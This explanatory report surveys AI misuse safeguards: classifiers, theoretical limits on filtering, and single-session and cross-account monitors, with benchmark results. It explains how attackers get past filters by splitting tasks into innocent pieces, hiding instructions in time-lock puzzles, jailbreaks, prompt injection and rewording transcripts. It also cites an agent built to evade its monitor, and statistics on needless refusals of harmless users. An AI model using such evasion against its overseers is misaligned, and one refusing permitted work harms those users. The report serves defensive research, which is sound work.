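Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold with a formula that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. They acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

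### What the newest filters look for

A filter recognises only the categories that its makers chose. In a post about Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
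| Benign | Fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

These classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although other classifiers may cover some of them. The false job applicant would therefore get past even a perfectly accurate cybersecurity filter. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one layer alongside access controls, the model's own safety training, and monitoring after the fact.

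The filters have a large effect in the categories they cover. When they flag a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5, the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without these safeguards, scores far higher. The filters therefore remove most of the extra help that the newer model could give an attacker.

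SC Media reports that a public bounty programme for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. It produced two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks, and no universal jailbreak.

These filters also triggered on harmless questions at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after launch sent the article's author to the weaker model, though the question soon worked normally. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. It found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, but critical is the top level of the draft severity scale in the company's post on Fable 5, so less severe jailbreaks may well exist.

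### Complete answers and agents' actions

Output filters work best when a single answer contains all of the harmful content. A full set of instructions for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asked for it and however they worded the request, so the filter can flag it without inferring intent. It can also catch an answer to a request that got past the input filter. But a fraudster's cover letter contains no harmful content for the filter to detect.

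A filter on chat text can also miss what an agent does. If an agent writes a program to a file in five steps, runs it and then tells the user "Finished", the filter checks only that harmless word. To check the rest, the provider has to apply the filter to the agent's files and tool calls. The filter can then check commands and code as the model generates them. But the model doesn't generate the programs that the agent downloads, and the command that starts one may contain only a file name. A monitor can also judge what the agent's actions do, but that is a different task from recognising forbidden content.

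Sharma and colleagues tested only a chatbot with preset questions. Anthropic has since tried longer tasks. SC Media describes an automated test in which an attacker had up to 400 turns, with retries, to get a model to do offensive cybersecurity work. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and did not represent real attacks. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic tasks.

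### Why no filter can decide every case

These figures describe particular filters, and a better one might make fewer mistakes. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *LLM Censorship* whether any filter could be perfect. Language models often write programs, and a filter may need to know what a program does. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that if some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

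Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would delete a user's files. For any program A, we could write a new program that runs A in a sealed simulation and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files only if A finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

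The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly cover real machines or texts of limited length, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice. The theorem does not rule out a filter that is right about nearly every program people actually request. It also does not rule out a filter that blocks every harmful program by permitting only those it can verify as safe, though such a filter would reject many harmless programs too.

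Their second result does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer on request, and that a transformed version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can reverse the transformation. Under these assumptions, a filter that reads only outputs must permit either everything or nothing.

The proof starts with a filter that permits some texts and forbids others. The user may have told the model to swap a permitted text with a forbidden one, so that the permitted text stands for the forbidden one. A filter that sees only the output cannot rule this out, so it has to forbid the permitted text too. The same argument applies to every other permitted text, so the filter has to forbid them all.

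The weak point is the requirement to forbid any text that *could* be a disguise. That would rule out even a thank-you note, because people might have agreed on a code in which it means something terrible. Real filters can instead block text based on how likely it is to be a disguise.

Filters can also look at more than the output. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result does not apply to methods that read both the input and the output, and that they did not consider methods that use the model's internal state. Anthropic's later system reads both and also uses the internal state. The theorem therefore describes a real weakness of the older output filter, which engineers have since partly worked around. Filters that read both the input and the output still face the problem of deciding what a program does.

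### Information that adds up

Even a filter that judged every text correctly would be vulnerable to decomposition. Glukhov and colleagues describe a forbidden result as a set of permitted pieces plus a structure, which is the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. The structure can stay in the user's head, where filters can't check it. They credit Isaac Asimov with an early version of the idea, in which several robots together poison a person by each doing something that seems innocent.

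This does not make every permitted answer dangerous, because the user must also know how the pieces fit together or have a tool that can combine them. A model that can print the alphabet has, in a sense, supplied all the pieces of every forbidden text, but someone who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text and has learned nothing from the model.

To measure how much someone learns, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compared an attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after a series of permitted ones. Their measure of leakage is

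leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

If an attacker's confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the logarithm is multiplied by p_after. This is sensible, since in the second case the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

In a small experiment, weak models tried to answer multiple-choice questions about biological and chemical weapons with help from a stronger model behind input and output filters. The weak models either split the question up or used a standard jailbreaking method. On biology questions, average leakage with a Llama model as the attacker was 0.59 for splitting and 0.28 for the jailbreak. With a Mistral model, it was 0.95 and 0.43. Splitting also leaked more on chemistry questions, though the difference was not statistically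 significant for Mistral. The filter was Llama Guard 3 8B, the same small classifier that did poorly on decomposed requests in the previous section, so a stronger filter might have leaked less.

The paper's theoretical part gives conditions that guarantee a limit on leakage. If each answer leaks at most ε on average and the answers do not depend on each other in a harmful way, k answers leak at most kε in total. A provider that wants to keep the total below E must therefore keep the leakage from each answer below E/k.

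One way to do this is to withhold answers at random. If the most revealing answer would leak L, the system gives the model's real answer with probability

t = min(ε / L, 1)

and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty reply. Suppose L is 0.5 and the provider wants at most 1 unit of leakage over 20 answers. Then ε is 0.05 and t is 0.1, so nine out of ten answers come back empty. For 200 answers, it would be 99 out of 100. Honest users lose the same share of answers wherever the provider applies this method.

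Random withholding is a crude defence, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for any method that offers such a guarantee. The information an honest user can get is at most ε plus two quantities. The first measures how much the honest question differs from the nearest forbidden one, and the second measures how far the answers steer an attacker towards harmless conclusions. A chemistry student whose question has little to do with weapons may therefore lose little information, while a vaccine researcher who needs the same facts as an attacker loses nearly as much as the attacker does.

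These results concern the worst case. The total amount revealed can be less than kε, because 20 answers about cover letters might all reveal the same thing. The provider would also need to list the forbidden questions and estimate what attackers already know, which seems hopeless for something as broad as fraud. The calculation also assumes that the defence treats each answer separately. A monitor that tracks what a user has learned could withhold only the later, more revealing answers, which would help as long as the attacker can't open another account.

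### Filters weaker than the model they guard

The proofs so far place no limit on the filter's computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, considered filters that are faster than the model, as practical filters need to be. Their main result uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a set amount of computing to unlock. One version requires the solver to calculate

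r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after dividing a huge power of r by n. The solver has to square a number t times in a row, and as far as anyone knows, extra computers do not speed this up. The person who made the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers that multiply to n. With n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 10, for example, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. Knowing the factors 3 and 11, the maker can reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 4 and calculate 2⁴ = 16 directly. Real puzzles use numbers far too large for anyone to factor.

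A prompt could in principle look like an ordinary request but contain a harmful instruction locked in this way. A model with enough computing time could unlock and follow it, but a much faster filter could not unlock it. Ball and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, there are models for which no input filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish such prompts from innocent ones. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a slower filter fails if it is limited to polynomial time, which rules out breaking the encryption by brute force.

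The proof shows only that there are models for which the limit holds. The researchers construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys whatever it finds. They admit that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw once thought to be only theoretical. That is a fair reason not to declare an input filter secure, but it doesn't show how often the filters on Claude or Gemini fail.

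The theorem on input filters also leaves the provider other options. After the model has unlocked the instruction, an output filter may recognise its answer as harmful, or a probe may find traces of the instruction in the model's activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety. This is a reason to use probes and to train the model itself to refuse, although neither guarantees safety either.

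A separate theorem covers output filters, and it applies even if the filter also reads the request and runs for longer than the model. In this case, the harm itself cannot be recognised in any reasonable time. The paper's example is a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, with effects that become clear only after someone carries it out. This is a serious problem if the model is malicious and much cleverer than its overseers. It matters less for most misuse, where the user wants working malware or a usable recipe, which a competent reader could often recognise.

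### What attackers still have to pay

These proofs rule out a perfect filter for all possible programs, codes and models, but they don't give a failure rate. A provider may be satisfied with a filter that makes most attacks slow, unreliable or expensive, and there is decent evidence that filters can do this. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, four techniques got answers to all eight questions despite the older pair of filters, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. The only one that beat the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

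Evading filters can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two techniques for getting past the older filters and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Such errors would hinder an amateur who can't tell which answers are wrong, though a more skilful attacker might find a technique that reduces accuracy less.

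A project with many steps multiplies these difficulties. The most successful person in the 2025 tests got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of success at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that filters could reduce the help available for long processes by several orders of magnitude. They rightly call it illustrative, because a technique that works on one step probably works on similar ones, and attackers can try again or look up a missing step elsewhere. The 60% also comes from the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

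If someone finds a jailbreak and publishes it, everyone else can use it without the effort of finding it, until the provider blocks it. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore includes how easily an attacker could obtain a technique, as well as how much it adds to the tools they already have. In the company's example, a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell software vulnerability would have been severe in December 2021 but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

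Decomposition avoids most of these drawbacks. In the 2024 experiment by Glukhov and colleagues, the filter raised about one flag per 33 attacks (0.03 per attack) when the Llama model split up biology questions. The attacker's main difficulty was working out what to ask and how to combine the answers. That may be hard for someone trying to make a weapon, but a fraudulent job applicant already knows they need a cover letter and interview practice.

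## Recognising a harmful goal within one conversation

A request for one cover letter is ordinary, but it is suspicious when the same person asks for three under three different names. A monitor can detect this only if it still has the first two letters when it sees the third. A sequential monitor rereads the whole conversation at every turn and assesses the steps together. The exchange classifiers in the previous section similarly assess a single request together with its answer.

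After message t, the monitor gives the conversation so far a suspicion score s_t, for example from 1 to 10. If the score is below a threshold θ, the turn goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor stops the conversation or alerts a reviewer. The first flag therefore comes at

t* = min{t : s_t ≥ θ}.

Rereading the whole conversation after each message takes much more computation than reading each message once. For a conversation of 30 messages of 200 tokens each, the monitor processes 93,000 tokens instead of 6,000. Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check had a 0.5% chance of flagging a harmless conversation and the checks were independent, 20 checks would flag about 9.5% of harmless conversations. Real checks overlap heavily, so the true figure would be lower, but the false-positive rate per message still understates the rate per conversation.

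### Adding up the steps

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DecomposedHarm, a test set of 4,634 tasks covering questions, image generation and work by AI agents. Each harmful task splits a goal into smaller requests, and a label marks the request that makes the goal achievable. A monitor gets credit if it flags the conversation at or before that request.

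One monitor reads the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that the goal is harmful. Using a small model with a carefully written prompt, it reached a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and cut cost by 90% and delay by 50%. Mixing in unrelated requests made harmful goals harder for models to recognise, but the monitor still performed well.

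Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, reused the agent tasks, of which 582 are harmful and 583 harmless. A typical harmful task has seven requests. The researchers had Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, play an agent carrying out each task, which produced full transcripts with tool calls. Variations and a second type of attack brought the total to about 6,200 transcripts. The researchers then compared 17 monitor configurations, including nine of Chen and colleagues' prompts.

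With Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false-positive rate of at most 10%, five of those nine prompts caught 93% to 95% of the harmful conversations. The other four prompts included worked examples, and with them the monitor gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep false positives within the limit. Chen and colleagues had found worked examples helpful, so a prompt that suits one monitor model may fail on another.

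Longer reasoning wasn't reliably worth the extra output either. Asking Gemma to reason step by step before scoring multiplied its output by 49 to 80 and raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.04. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6 as the monitor, the same instruction multiplied output by 38 to 113 and lowered the AUC slightly.

Pramod and colleagues also inserted harmless requests into about half the gaps between harmful ones. Recall fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points, which supports the earlier finding that sequential monitors can cope with unrelated material.

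Reading the whole conversation improved detection for all nine models tested both ways. With Gemma, the AUC rose from 0.90 for a monitor that saw only the agent's latest message to 0.96 for one that saw everything. But even 0.90 is high, and well above what Brown and colleagues' classifier scored on isolated pieces of dangerous questions. The agents in these transcripts often do something openly harmful, such as logging in with a stolen password, which a monitor can recognise without context. A job fraud that consists of cover letters and code might never contain such a step.

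A 10% false-positive rate is also far too high for a large provider, because malicious conversations are so rare that most flags would be wrong. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit to 2%, most of their main Gemma monitors had no usable threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave whole-number scores, which allowed only coarse changes to the threshold. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless conversations, while a threshold of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55% of the harmful ones.

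### Stories told over several pictures

Images can also together convey a message that none of them shows alone. A Nazi picture book from 1936 conveys an antisemitic claim by contrasting two pictures, one of a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer and the other of the couple in poverty and the lawyer fat and rich.

In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) adapted 55 stories from the online forum 4chan into sequences of two to five image requests, and ran them in two languages and three visual styles on five image models. When a model produced all the pictures, the sequence conveyed the hateful message in 80% to 99% of cases. The two models with the lowest rates garbled Chinese writing inside the pictures, which sometimes destroyed the message, so their lower rates don't mean they were safer.

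Existing detectors did poorly on the finished pictures, even when they could examine a whole story at once. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 67.5% of the hateful stories, and no dedicated image-safety tool caught more than 34.9%. The same Gemini model did much better as a sequential monitor that read all the user's prompts before each new picture. It caught 107 of 110 hateful sequences (97.3%) and wrongly flagged two of 110 harmless ones (1.8%). The harmless stories had characters and settings similar to those in the hateful ones, so the monitor couldn't rely on the subject matter. When the user supplied the first picture, the monitor caught 92.6% of hateful sequences and flagged no harmless ones.

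A prompt describes in words what a picture is supposed to convey, which probably makes the monitor's job easier. In the examples Leng and colleagues print, the last request supplies the line that gives the earlier scenes their meaning, so a monitor that reads it before the model draws the picture can still stop the story. But someone who finishes a decomposed task outside the conversation never sends the request that would reveal the goal.

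### When the flag should come

A flag is of little use after an agent has emailed stolen data to a criminal. Pramod and colleagues therefore measured whether each monitor's first flag fell inside a "harm window",

W = [E, O_exec],

where E is the message in which the agent first commits to a harmful action, and O_exec is the tool call that carries out the overall goal. A flag before E counts as early and one after O_exec as late.

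In one transcript, with messages numbered 0 to 71, an agent helps steal a company's financial data. At message 14 it drafts an email asking employees for their passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending it. It then collects the passwords, logs in and, at message 68, makes the tool call that emails the data out. The window for a timely flag runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 is early because the agent has only written a draft, and a flag at message 71 is too late because the data has already been sent.

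The results below use Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall is the share of harmful conversations flagged at any point, and both percentages are the best each monitor achieved with at most 10% false positives.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Latest agent message; its action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| User's requests and tool results; probability of a harmful goal (Chen and colleagues' basic prompt) | 0.95 | 94% | 14% |
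| Whole conversation; overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation; agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations picked out by another call to the model | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitors separate harmful from harmless conversations well but time their flags badly. The window figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same conversations they used for scoring. With thresholds fixed in advance, the figures were about 12 percentage points lower on average.

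Almost all the badly timed flags were early, and at most 3% of harmful conversations got their first flag too late. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of the early flags. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting the password email or searching for a victim's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably late, and one had no apparent justification.

The scoring method also makes some flags count as early. The monitor that judges overall intent often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it, but the window can open only on an agent's message. Moving those flags to the agent's next message raised the monitor's result from 17% to 41%.

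Most of these early flags, then, look like successes in preventing misuse. But a reviewer who gets a flag at message 14 has only a draft to judge, and a company training its staff to spot fraudulent emails might write the same draft. An early flag is therefore weak grounds for banning someone, though it is a good reason to look more closely.

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to estimate when a conversation will turn harmful, so that it can be flagged early, much as *PreAct-Bench* sets out to do for agents' misconduct. After each turn, the system estimates the probability that harm will first occur at the next turn, at the turn after that, and so on, plus the probability that no harm will occur within the forecast period. If the probabilities for the next three turns are 10%, 25% and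 30%, the chance of harm within three turns is 65%, and an operator could set a threshold on that total.

Lin and colleagues built a system that predicted 88.3% of harmful outcomes, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. They built it from a dataset of 10,000 conversations, half of which were harmful. Harmful conversations are far rarer in real traffic, so most of the system's warnings there would be false. A warning might therefore justify a closer look by a second monitor, but not a refusal.

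### Judging the action or the text

The second type of attack in the Pramod benchmark is prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides an instruction in material that the agent reads. For example, an agent summarising a user's inbox might open an email containing an instruction to send money to a stranger. The user is innocent, and the harm depends on whether the agent obeys.

The monitor that judged the overall intent of a conversation had an AUC of 0.52 on these transcripts, hardly better than guessing. Every transcript contained a malicious instruction, including the harmless ones, where the agent ignored it and finished the user's task. Because the same malicious text appears in both cases, rating how malicious the text is does little to distinguish them. This monitor gave the top score to 63% of the harmless transcripts, so any threshold that flagged anything had a false-positive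 rate of at least 63%.

Pramod and colleagues fixed most of this by giving the monitor the same conversation but asking it to rate the agent's current action. The AUC rose to 0.985, and 95% of first flags fell inside the window. The change lowered AUC on decomposed tasks by less than 0.01.

Chen and colleagues' prompts also leave out the agent's replies, so the monitor can't tell whether the agent obeyed. When the researchers added the replies to the basic prompt and asked about the agent's latest action, the prompt's AUC on injections rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6.

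Ready-made safety classifiers also did worse on injections. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 0.91 on decomposed tasks but 0.80 on injections, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.90 and 0.63. Their categories describe harmful content, and none covers an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with the researchers' own list made no difference on injections.

Judging an agent's actions works best when the agent has to act to do harm. In an ordinary chat, the only action is the answer, so the monitor again has to judge text that may have been written to look harmless.

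### Conversations in which the model refused

If an agent realises what a series of requests is for and refuses to continue, flagging the conversation prevents no harm. To see how often monitors flag such conversations, Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts up to the point where the agent first committed to something harmful, then ended the copies with a refusal.

On nine of the ten models that ran it, the monitor that judged overall intent flagged between 82% and 99% of these conversations and gave the refusal itself an average score of about 7 to 9 out of 10. The refusals briefly name the concern, for example that the requests appear to enable fraud, and a monitor rating the user's intent can reasonably take this as confirmation.

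Monitors that judged the agent's action almost never flagged the refusal itself. They still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most models because of earlier preparatory steps.

Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives. That is right if the monitor's job is to stop the agent, because the agent has already stopped. It is less convincing if the job is to find people who misuse the system, since all these conversations came from tasks with harmful goals. A provider could still record the refused attempt, which may matter if the same account tries again in another session. But it should count these records separately, or they will take up time that reviewers need for attacks still in progress.

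### Transcripts written by one model

Gemma 4 wrote all the agent's messages in the decomposed tasks, invented the results of the tool calls and wrote the refusals. It was also given the harmful goal, so it could have left clues that a real agent would not leave. To test this, the researchers regenerated 50 harmful transcripts without giving Gemma the goal. A monitor flagged 40 of the new transcripts and 42 of the originals. This makes obvious clues unlikely, though the transcripts may share subtler patterns.

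Such transcripts are good for comparing monitors because every monitor reads the same material. Judging actions worked better on injections for every monitor model that ran both versions. These models came from several companies, so the advantage is unlikely to result from Gemma reading its own writing. The absolute detection rates are much less informative about real traffic, where honest users change their minds, paste in odd documents and leave tasks half finished.

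The timing results also depend on where another model, Claude Opus 5, marked the start of harm in the decomposed tasks. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same transcripts, it chose the same message in 27. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful transcripts, and the researchers excluded those from the timing results.

Tests on stored transcripts also can't show how an attacker would adapt to the monitor. When Gemma reworded transcripts without changing the agent's actions, it got at most 5 of 40 past a monitor. In SLEIGHT-Bench, a separate test that Pramod and colleagues cite, the agent itself was the attacker and its attacks were designed to evade detection. A Claude Opus 4.6 monitor never caught 20 of the 40 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Someone misusing an agent can change the requests but can't script its every action, so their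 chances of evading a monitor could be anywhere between these results.

### Asking, limiting and diverting

When early flags are often wrong, ending the conversation is a drastic response. A monitor can instead have the model ask what the answer is for, leave out some detail or suggest a safer task.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, trained a small monitor called TrajSafe. It reads the conversation after each user message and either does nothing or gives the model private advice on how to reply. The advice ranges from answering with some added caution to refusing. Between these, it can be to ask about the purpose, limit the content or steer towards another goal.

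In training, the monitor earned

R = ½(1 − h) + ½s,

where h is how harmful the conversation became, from 0 to 1, and s rewards restraint. In a harmless conversation, s is 1 if the monitor never intervenes. A single intervention in ten turns cuts s to 0.27 and the total reward from 1 to about 0.64. In a malicious conversation, s is 1 for one or two interventions and 0 for none, and it falls again from the third onwards.

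The researchers tested TrajSafe on 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios, with another model playing the user. They compared it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a filter that read all the user's messages and warned the model replying to the user when it flagged something.

| Model | Malicious conversations with harmful help: no monitor / filter / TrajSafe | Harmless conversations with a refusal: no monitor / filter / TrajSafe |
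|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% / 30% / 10% | 9% / 55% / 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% / 14% / 1% | 21% / 62% / 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14% / 6% / 1% | 12% / 53% / 15% |

TrajSafe prevented more harm than the filter and caused far fewer needless refusals. It was also faster. With Llama, the average turn took 9.6 seconds without a monitor, 12.9 with TrajSafe and 18.3 with the filter. In malicious conversations, TrajSafe mostly diverted the conversation or asked questions rather than refusing outright.

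The simulated users followed a written plan, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such users can't represent the variety of real attackers. This limitation matters most for questions about a user's purpose, because a real criminal can lie. An answer is still useful if it commits the user to a story that later requests may contradict.

A model can also learn to adjust its response to a conversation's risk. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to set out an innocent and a malicious reading of the conversation before each reply and rate how plausible each is. The model then gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3 and declines at 4 or 5. Training penalised a score one point too low twice as heavily as a score one point too high.

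Across seven multi-turn attack methods, the defence cut the average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best competing defence. The model still answered 93.3% of sensitive but harmless requests. Considering both readings should make the model less likely to refuse just because the topic is sensitive.

The middle option, a limited answer, needs care because Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers to ambiguous prompts were often unsafe. They also found that models more often stayed safe across the harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of a task when users asked for a plan than when they asked for an explanation or help with a fault. A plan looks risky, but an explanation of why something fails can reveal a weak point without giving any instructions.

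Honest users have good reason to prefer a question about what they meant to a refusal. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who talked to chatbots about their mental health, many participants felt insulted or watched when a model treated them as a risk. When one participant was discussing how alcohol affects people as they age, the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Participants wanted models to ask for clarification before refusing.

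*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much more help models give after users explain themselves. Simulated users sent 14 models 398 requests that looked harmful but had an innocent purpose, then followed up on the answers. The first answers gave users between 11% and 38% of the harmless information they needed, depending on the model. After the users explained themselves, this rose to between 37% and 75%. Objecting or rewording the request without explaining helped much less. GPT-5.4 went from 31% to 65% with an explanation, but only to 43% without one.

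The explanations also led models to give more harmful material, although every user in the test was honest. Zheng and colleagues rated the worst answer in each conversation from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 30 percentage points more of the needed information, while its average harm rating rose from 1.5 to 2.1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B supplied 45 points more, but its rating rose from 1.5 to 3.9.

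## Following one account across separate sessions

A model normally starts each session without access to earlier ones, but the user keeps the answers from all of them. A monitor that reads one session at a time can therefore miss malicious intent spread across several.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models over 1,080 runs and counted a run as harmful if the model supplied at least half of what a harmful task required. That happened in 18.7% of runs when the whole task came in one request, 26% when it came in stages within one conversation, and 37.4% when each stage had its own session. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful increase. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failed attempts in separate sessions, which suggests that models use earlier stages they can see to recognise the purpose.

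To close the gap, a monitor has to keep some evidence from each session under the user's account and judge it all together, but it is hard to choose what to keep.

### Keeping the most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues, whose classifier did poorly on isolated pieces of dangerous questions, also built a monitor that classifies users. For each account, it keeps a buffer of the requests that their trained classifier scored as most suspicious, up to a maximum of 30. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the buffer and labels the user harmful or harmless. The system refuses later requests from a user labelled harmful.

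The buffer keeps an alarming question for as long as its score stays in the top 30, even if the user then spends a month asking for recipes. A simpler monitor would read only the last 30 requests, which would no longer include the question. The buffer also needs fairly little storage and only one extra call to a model.

The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users with between 10 and 400 requests each. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the much smaller Llama Guard 3 8B, which they had trained on similar attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Working out what 30 requests have in common probably takes more general ability than scoring one.

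Large numbers of harmless requests still drove up false positives for every judge. An AUC of 0.76 means a harmless request outscores a harmful one 24% of the time, so the more harmless requests an account has, the more of them rank above each harmful one. As a rough estimate, an account with 4 harmful requests among 40 would have about 9 harmless ones ranked above each harmful one on average, and the harmful ones would usually stay in the buffer. With 4 among 400, the average would be about 95, and many of the harmful requests would drop out. Harmless requests outside this test, such as recipes, should be easier to rank below harmful ones.

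Brown and colleagues report that the buffer performs much better than single-request checks when harmful requests are rare. At 90% recall, the precision of single-request checks fell from 15.6% when one request in ten was harmful to almost zero when one in 4,000 was. The buffer's precision stayed between 13% and 19%, so even at its best, more than four in five of the users it flagged were false positives. The comparison with single-request checks overstates the buffer's advantage, because the single-request figures appear to count requests, while the buffer's figures count users. As harmful requests become rarer, precision per request is bound to fall, but the share of harmful users need not change.

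### Compressing the whole history

Ranking requests by how dangerous each one looks is poorly suited to finding an attack whose pieces look ordinary. A monitor can instead keep the messages most unusual for the account, or keep everything and rely on a model that can read very long texts.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared these options on simulated logs of AI agents working in companies. Each of 26 logs contained an attack spread over roughly 25 sessions. Another 28 logs were harmless, though half of those contained realistic work that looked suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every log, reading either one session at a time, the full log, or a buffer of up to 50 entries ranked by how unusual they were. For a harder version of the test, another model reworded many of the suspicious sessions so that they no longer stood out on their own.

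| What the judge read | Attacks caught, original test | Attacks caught, harder test | False alarms on suspicious-looking harmless logs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

Reading the full log did not help the model much. On the harder test, it caught five attacks that it had missed when reading single sessions, but it missed six that it had caught from single sessions. Nothing was cut off, because even the longest log took up less than 15% of the text the model could read at once. The model seems to have overlooked the attacks among the routine work.

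The buffer did best on the harder test, though 26 attacks are too few to be sure of the ranking. It caught six attacks that reading single sessions missed, and missed one that reading single sessions caught. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. Azarafrooz used first-draft prompts and only one family of models, and describes the benchmark as a first look at which designs are feasible.

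### Recording what the user has obtained

Both kinds of buffer have to select the important messages early. In a decomposed task, one piece may become significant only when another arrives weeks later, and by then the monitor may have discarded the first. Isak and Dressman's own monitor, Magnet, avoids this by keeping a checklist for each account instead of a selection of messages.

Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads what the AI produced, but not what the user asked for, and marks each component 1 if the output supplied it and 0 if it did not. The account's record combines these marks:

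V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ,

where vⱼ is the list of marks for session j and ∨ means "or", so a component counts as obtained if any session supplied it. The monitor flags the account when the record covers a chosen fraction of the components for any attack. For an attack with four components and a threshold of 75%, five sessions might go as follows:

| Session | Supplied in this session | Account record | Share of components |
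|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1000 | 1000 | 25% |
| 2 | 0000 | 1000 | 25% |
| 3 | 0100 | 1100 | 50% |
| 4 | 1000 | 1100 | 50% |
| 5 | 0010 | 1110 | 75% |

The second session is harmless and the fourth repeats a component the user already has, so neither changes the record. The fifth session brings the record to three of the four components, and the monitor flags the account. A reviewer can then see which components the user has, which is more informative than a suspicion score alone.

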